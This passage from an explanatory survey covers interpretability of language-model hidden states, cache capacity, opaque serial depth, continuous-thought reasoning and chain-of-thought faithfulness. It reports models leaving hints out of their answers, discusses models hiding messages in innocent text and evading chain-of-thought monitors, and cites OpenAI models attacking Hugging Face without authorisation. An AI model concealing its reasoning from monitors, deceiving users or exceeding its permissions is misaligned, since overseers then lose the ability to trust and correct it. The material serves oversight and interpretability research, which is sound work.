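t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average hidden state for the word w, μ is the average for all words, and Σ describes how the hidden states vary. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The resulting direction distinguishes passages leading to w from other passages, whether w has one token or four.

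On 126 questions, the J-lens found single-token intermediate steps well but did much worse with longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well with all lengths. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do this. The limit to single tokens therefore comes at least partly from the J-lens, since the model also uses directions for words longer than one token.

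Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, and a researcher has to choose its vocabulary in advance. The researchers also built an "oracle lens" for Haiku 4.5, which trains a second model to describe a hidden state in short phrases. In a conversation about a medicine overdose, one phrase referred to a toxic dosage before Haiku had started its reply. But both new lenses start from text that the model might produce, so neither can show whether the middle layers also use concepts that no word or phrase expresses.

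Sparse autoencoder features provide a hint that the middle layers may work with words. The researchers measured how strongly the next layer's MLP responded to a direction compared with a random one. The response to J-lens vectors rose to about ten times the random level in the middle layers, while the response to the output weights of single neurons stayed near the random level. Some of this difference is expected, because J-lens vectors come from derivatives through the later layers and so favour directions to which those layers respond. But in some middle layers, the autoencoder features most closely aligned with J-lens vectors produced an even stronger response. The researchers suspect that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses, and that these features are closer to them.

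Because of the lens's bias, the 10% figure covers only what a small number of single-token vectors can explain, and a better set of directions might explain more. The figure also measures size, which is a poor guide to importance, as the 5 in the final state (2, 0, 5) shows. Intermediate steps can therefore pass through word-related directions even though most of the hidden state lies elsewhere. The model also uses the rest of the state, since it can continue a Spanish passage and break lines correctly without relying on the corresponding words in the J-space.

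### Outside assessments and replies

Anthropic asked neuroscientists, philosophers and an interpretability researcher to comment on the study, and they differ in what they find convincing (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which gave the study its title. According to this theory, information becomes conscious in the brain when it enters a shared "workspace" from which many specialised systems can use it. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark finding, but the first draft of their commentary raised two objections that led to new experiments.

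One objection was that the study hadn't shown information entering the J-space all at once, as it does in the brain's workspace. In reply, the researchers mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions smoothly. From about layer 38, where J-lens readings start to make sense, it settled near one country or the other and switched abruptly at a certain mixture. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the experiment shows a quick transition to one of the two possibilities.

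They also thought 25 concepts were a lot compared with the three or four items people can typically hold in working memory. The researchers then had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared in the J-lens at any time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few items, including words it hadn't read yet.

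An animal list therefore seems to activate one idea that the J-lens can display only by listing many words. Dehaene and Naccache had already argued that the technique might inflate the count in this way. This is also a reason not to take the individual words in a reading too literally.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, doubt the comparison with a workspace for another reason. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules that each do fairly sophisticated work independently. A language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules. Butlin and colleagues find the case for a workspace inconclusive, though they accept that word-related directions broadly influence later computation.

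Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, sets aside the comparison with the brain in his commentary and argues that the study gives overwhelming evidence for a kind of working memory in which models store intermediate results. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The replication matters because the main experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. He is less sure about the finer details and thinks some of them may not hold in other models.

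Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France as a separate step. It could combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" to get Paris. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then work about equally well at the same depth. The difference in timing that the researchers found in Claude is evidence against this explanation. But the two swaps were comparably effective in some of the prompts Nanda examined on Qwen, so the simpler explanation may still apply to some questions.

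He thinks it highly unlikely that a model's concepts correspond one to one with tokens. Many models split numbers into single digits, for example, but probably still have a direction for twenty-two. His explanation for why tokens work as well as they do is that many circuits need to share a direction for a concept such as basketball. Any direction would do, but the model sometimes has to output the word "basketball", so training repeatedly favours directions that raise that token's score, while other influences vary from text to text and cancel out. The shared direction would end up close to the token's without the model needing to represent the concept as a word.

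## What a model carries forward from one token to the next

Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, without writing the result in the text. The result could still affect later words, because each new position receives information from earlier positions in addition to their tokens.

### The token and the stored keys and values

One way information passes from one position to the next is through the token itself. The model picks a token from the final probabilities, looks up its embedding and starts again at the first layer. It discards the final hidden state.

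The other route is attention. At every layer, the model computes keys and values from each position's hidden state. The keys determine how much weight later positions give to that position, and the values are what they copy from it. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, models store the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that they only have to compute new ones for the latest token.

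Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that later positions can read a result from the cache only in layers above the one that computed it. Layer 20, for example, computes its keys and values from the hidden state that layer 19 produced. If an earlier position worked something out in layer 19, a later position can read it from layer 20 onward, but not in its first 19 layers. In a model with 32 layers, the result can therefore pass through at most 13 more layers, however many tokens follow. The lower layers can use it only if the model outputs it as a token.

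By the time the hidden state switches to the next token, the layers below have already stored their keys and values, so later positions can use more of the model's work than that token alone. If the hidden state contained "spider" 60% of the way through the layers, later positions can fetch it from about that depth on. But within one forward pass, a result can't return to an earlier layer. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the 42 appeared about 79% of the way through. If the next operation had needed a layer at 60%, the model would have had to write "42" first.

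Rofin and colleagues tested whether hidden states predict later tokens because the model has stored information for later use. They trained linear maps on hidden states of Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The maps relied more on features that help predict the next token than on features the model had developed for use at later positions. That fits the "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which information useful now happens to be useful later too. Because the maps only predict upcoming tokens, they can't show what other information the model retrieves from the cache at later positions.

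### How much each route could hold

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the sizes needed to compare the two routes in Llama 3 8B. Each token is one of about 128,000, so it conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits.

The model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which it divides among 32 attention heads, so each head works with 128 numbers. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, which leaves eight sets per layer. For each token the model stores

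32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 65,536 numbers

At 16 bits per value, the cache entry for one token takes up 128 KiB, or about a million bits. That is about 62,000 times the token's 17 bits.

Both figures measure capacity, and the second greatly overstates the difference in information. The keys and values follow entirely from the text and the model's weights. Once the earlier text is fixed, the new token can take only 128,000 values, so its cache entry can take at most that many and adds no more than 17 bits. If the cache is deleted, running the model on the same text restores it, apart from rounding differences. The cache matters because it holds results the model has already computed from the text, which a human reader can't see and the model doesn't have to compute again.

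### How long a silent calculation can be

The number of steps a model can take without writing anything is more informative than the number of bits it can store. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, such as tokens. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Multiplying two numbers takes one step. Adding eight numbers takes three, because the first step adds four pairs, the second adds the results in two pairs, and the third adds the last pair.

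For Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662 steps, and doubling the length adds only 20. A longer text gives the model more to process side by side but hardly lengthens the chain, since a path through the network can go up or across to a later position but never down. Only a written token leads back to the first layer.

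These numbers are upper limits, since a trained model may use only a small part of the available depth and there may be a shorter way to compute the same function. They also depend on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for counting a point as readable. The model must have learned from human-readable data to produce the outputs, training must not have added new kinds of output, and the model must not have been altered to treat the outputs as another type of data. A developer can check all three before training begins. But a chain of thought that later training has made illegible would still pass, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

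A model can also gain depth by running some of its layers several times before it writes a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source told *The Information* that OpenAI's Astra does this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out long calculations, although a better-trained model may get much more done in the same number of steps.

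### Feeding the hidden state back

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed GPT-2's final hidden state directly back in as the next input embedding, without first converting it to a token. They called such a state a continuous thought and the method Coconut. The first layer then receives the full hidden state rather than the embedding of one of 50,257 tokens.

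The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first reasoning step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. The loss covered only the remaining text, so a continuous thought had to help predict what came after it but didn't have to reproduce the step it replaced.

They tested the model on GSM8k, which contains school math problems, and on two sets of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle in the harder set, ProsQA, has many statements such as "Every dax is a wug", followed by a question about which of two categories something belongs to.

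| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Direct answer, trained without reasoning | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same gradual training, with nothing in their place | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Most of the model's large gain over written reasoning on ProsQA, where it scored 97%, must come from the gradual training, because it did nearly as well with pause tokens, which carry no message, and with no thoughts at all. On GSM8k the continuous thoughts themselves seem to matter, since they beat pause tokens by ten points, as expected from the depth argument. Both give the model more positions to work with, but only continuous thoughts return an intermediate result to the first layer. Written reasoning was still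 better than continuous thoughts by almost nine points, though it used about three times as many tokens.

Hao and colleagues also argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, they switched the model back to generating words after one continuous thought. It gave the most likely of four possible next steps a probability of only 33%. When they switched it back after two thoughts, it gave 87% to a step that followed from a different one of the four. The researchers compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree level by level. But an ordinary language model also spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain, so the spread alone doesn't show that the model is following several lines of reasoning.

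Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, repeated the ProsQA experiment with GPT-2 and three newer small models. Removing the continuous thoughts from the trained models lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. When the thoughts were decoded into tokens, the final answer ranked above the other candidates from the first step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest at first, and the final answer did so only at the end. The models with continuous thoughts had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

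Models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts also reflected uncertainty between the correct next step and other possible ones. The drop may overstate how much information the thoughts held. If the simplified puzzles also have two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted the model in other ways.

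*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports a more positive result. Its method requires the hidden reasoning steps to contain enough information to reconstruct the written steps that follow. The reasoning became 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter, and the study concludes that the hidden steps combine several chains of reasoning instead of compressing one. These results can all be correct, because a continuous thought has no fixed content. Training can make it hold several options, but it can also produce a model that doesn't use the thought when there is an easier way to reach the answer. Some thoughts resemble written steps. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought in a mathematics problem often decoded to an intermediate result.

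Wang and colleagues kept the token and added the hidden state to it. In their full-bandwidth transformer, the next input combines the embedding e of the sampled token with the previous final state h:

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the logistic function, which turns each number into one between 0 and 1. The token thus controls how much of each part of the transformed hidden state gets through. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the model trained on 200 billion tokens solved 64.5% of GSM8k problems with this feedback switched off and 67.9% with it on. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens solved 62.9%.

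The first two figures are the most useful to compare because the weights are the same and generating a token takes almost the same amount of computation. The comparison shows that the final state contains useful information that the token leaves out, at least in a model trained to use it. But on a harder mathematics test, feedback slightly lowered the score of one of the larger models, from 46.0% to 45.4%.

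Wang and colleagues say that the feedback doesn't change how serial depth grows with the length of the text, while Sheffield and colleagues treat this design as potentially adding a lot of opaque depth. Both are right. An ordinary transformer that writes 100 tokens already passes through its layers 100 times in a row, but a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass. With feedback, the chain can continue through the hidden state, so the text no longer has to contain the intermediate results.

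### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

A less drastic change is to feed back an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities:

e = Σ p(x) e_x

If the model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "30" a probability of 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "4" plus 0.4 times that of "30". *Soft Thinking* (2025) did this with existing models, without further training. With this method, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 62.7% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Without a rule for stopping the reasoning early, the scores fell to 73.3% and 57.0%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the method's reported advantage in mathematics over ordinary written reasoning as slight.

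They also tested whether QwQ-32B represents the options in such a mixture separately. At every 50th step, they replaced the mixture with its most probable token and compared the hidden states from the two inputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, and the logit lens gave nearly the same predictions for both. They conclude that the model settles on one token within the first few layers.

However, one token usually had most of the weight in these mixtures. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about the same as a 95.5% to 4.5% split between two tokens. A vector so close to one token's embedding should behave much like that token. The experiment shows that the mixtures rarely carried alternatives in practice, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do with an even split. When the weight was spread more evenly, the alternatives were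 mostly prepositions or punctuation marks, not different steps of the solution.

Citing research from 2025, *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) calls this tendency a "greedy pitfall", in which models rely mostly on the most probable token in the mixture. Using a mixture also involves no random choice, so a model given the same question follows the same path every time. This makes reinforcement learning difficult, because it compares different attempts at the same problem. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) therefore adds random noise to the mixtures during training.

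### What written reasoning leaves out

Most models still reason in ordinary tokens, which people can read. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test of this is to give the model a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) first records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the question again after a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning reveals that influence.

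Reasoning models write a long text before the answer they give to the user, and the two can differ sharply. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often each of them acknowledged a hint:

| Model | In the reasoning | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The reasoning of these models left out the hint in only 2% to 7% of cases, while their answers almost always left it out. The study highlights these models because this gap is so large, so other models may well omit hints from their reasoning more often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the gap also depends on the type of hint. Reasoning and answer diverged in 72.2% of cases with "consistency" hints but in 38.7% with hints that invite sycophancy. Longer reasoning made no meaningful difference.

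A mention of the hint is an imperfect sign of faithfulness. A model might work out the answer on its own and mention the professor only when checking it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, for instance if the steps show how the model was drawn toward C.

*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model many times from different points in its reasoning and records how the answers change, so its method doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions. If 40% of the continuations after the third sentence end in C, compared with 70% after the fourth, then the fourth sentence contributed a good deal to the answer. The method can distinguish a single bad argument from an unmentioned bias that builds up over many sentences.

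A hint can affect a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hint's keys and values stay in the cache, so attention can read them while the model writes its reasoning and again when it writes the answer. The hint can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning text that the model later reads. To separate these two routes, a researcher could delete the hint, keep the written reasoning and ask for the answer again. If the model still chooses the hinted answer, the reasoning text is enough to produce it.

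### Do word-like hidden states make written reasoning reliable?

A model can represent its intermediate steps as words without writing those words, though the word-like states still help someone who inspects them with a lens. The final hidden state comes to predict whatever the model is about to write, whether or not it is true. If a model adopts the professor's answer and then invents a geometric argument for it, its hidden states will approach the tokens of that argument just as they would for an honest one. Words in the middle layers can also be missing from the output, as "fake" and "fictional" were when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario.

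A model's written reasoning still has value, even though much happens inside the model, because the number of silent steps is limited. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers has to go through tokens at some point, and GPT-2's score on GSM8k was more than twice as high with written reasoning as without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 with tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. When the researchers tried to get the models to hide a certain behaviour from a monitor that read this text, the models struggled.

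Hint experiments test a very different situation, because a model can choose the professor's answer with hardly any calculation and without writing about it. Whether it mentions the hint therefore doesn't establish whether it could conceal a long plan or would mention other simple influences. The depth argument implies that written reasoning is most informative about hard problems and least informative about biases that need only a step or two of calculation.

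Even when a model needs its reasoning tokens, they may not mean what they appear to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares them to the saved state of a computer program, which contains what the program needs to continue, not a record of what it has done. For example, a model that writes "21" might have computed 4 + 17 or 3 × 7, or recalled the number from memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a transformer could in theory hide messages in innocent-looking text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed.

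A model's chain of thought can be valuable evidence even when it is incomplete. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

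Changing a written step can show whether the model uses it. Suppose a model writes "21" as a step in calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If someone replaces "21" with "22" and the answer changes from 49 to 51, the model relied on the written number. If the answer stays at 49, the written "21" may have been unnecessary, because the model could have computed the sum at an earlier position and kept it in the cache.
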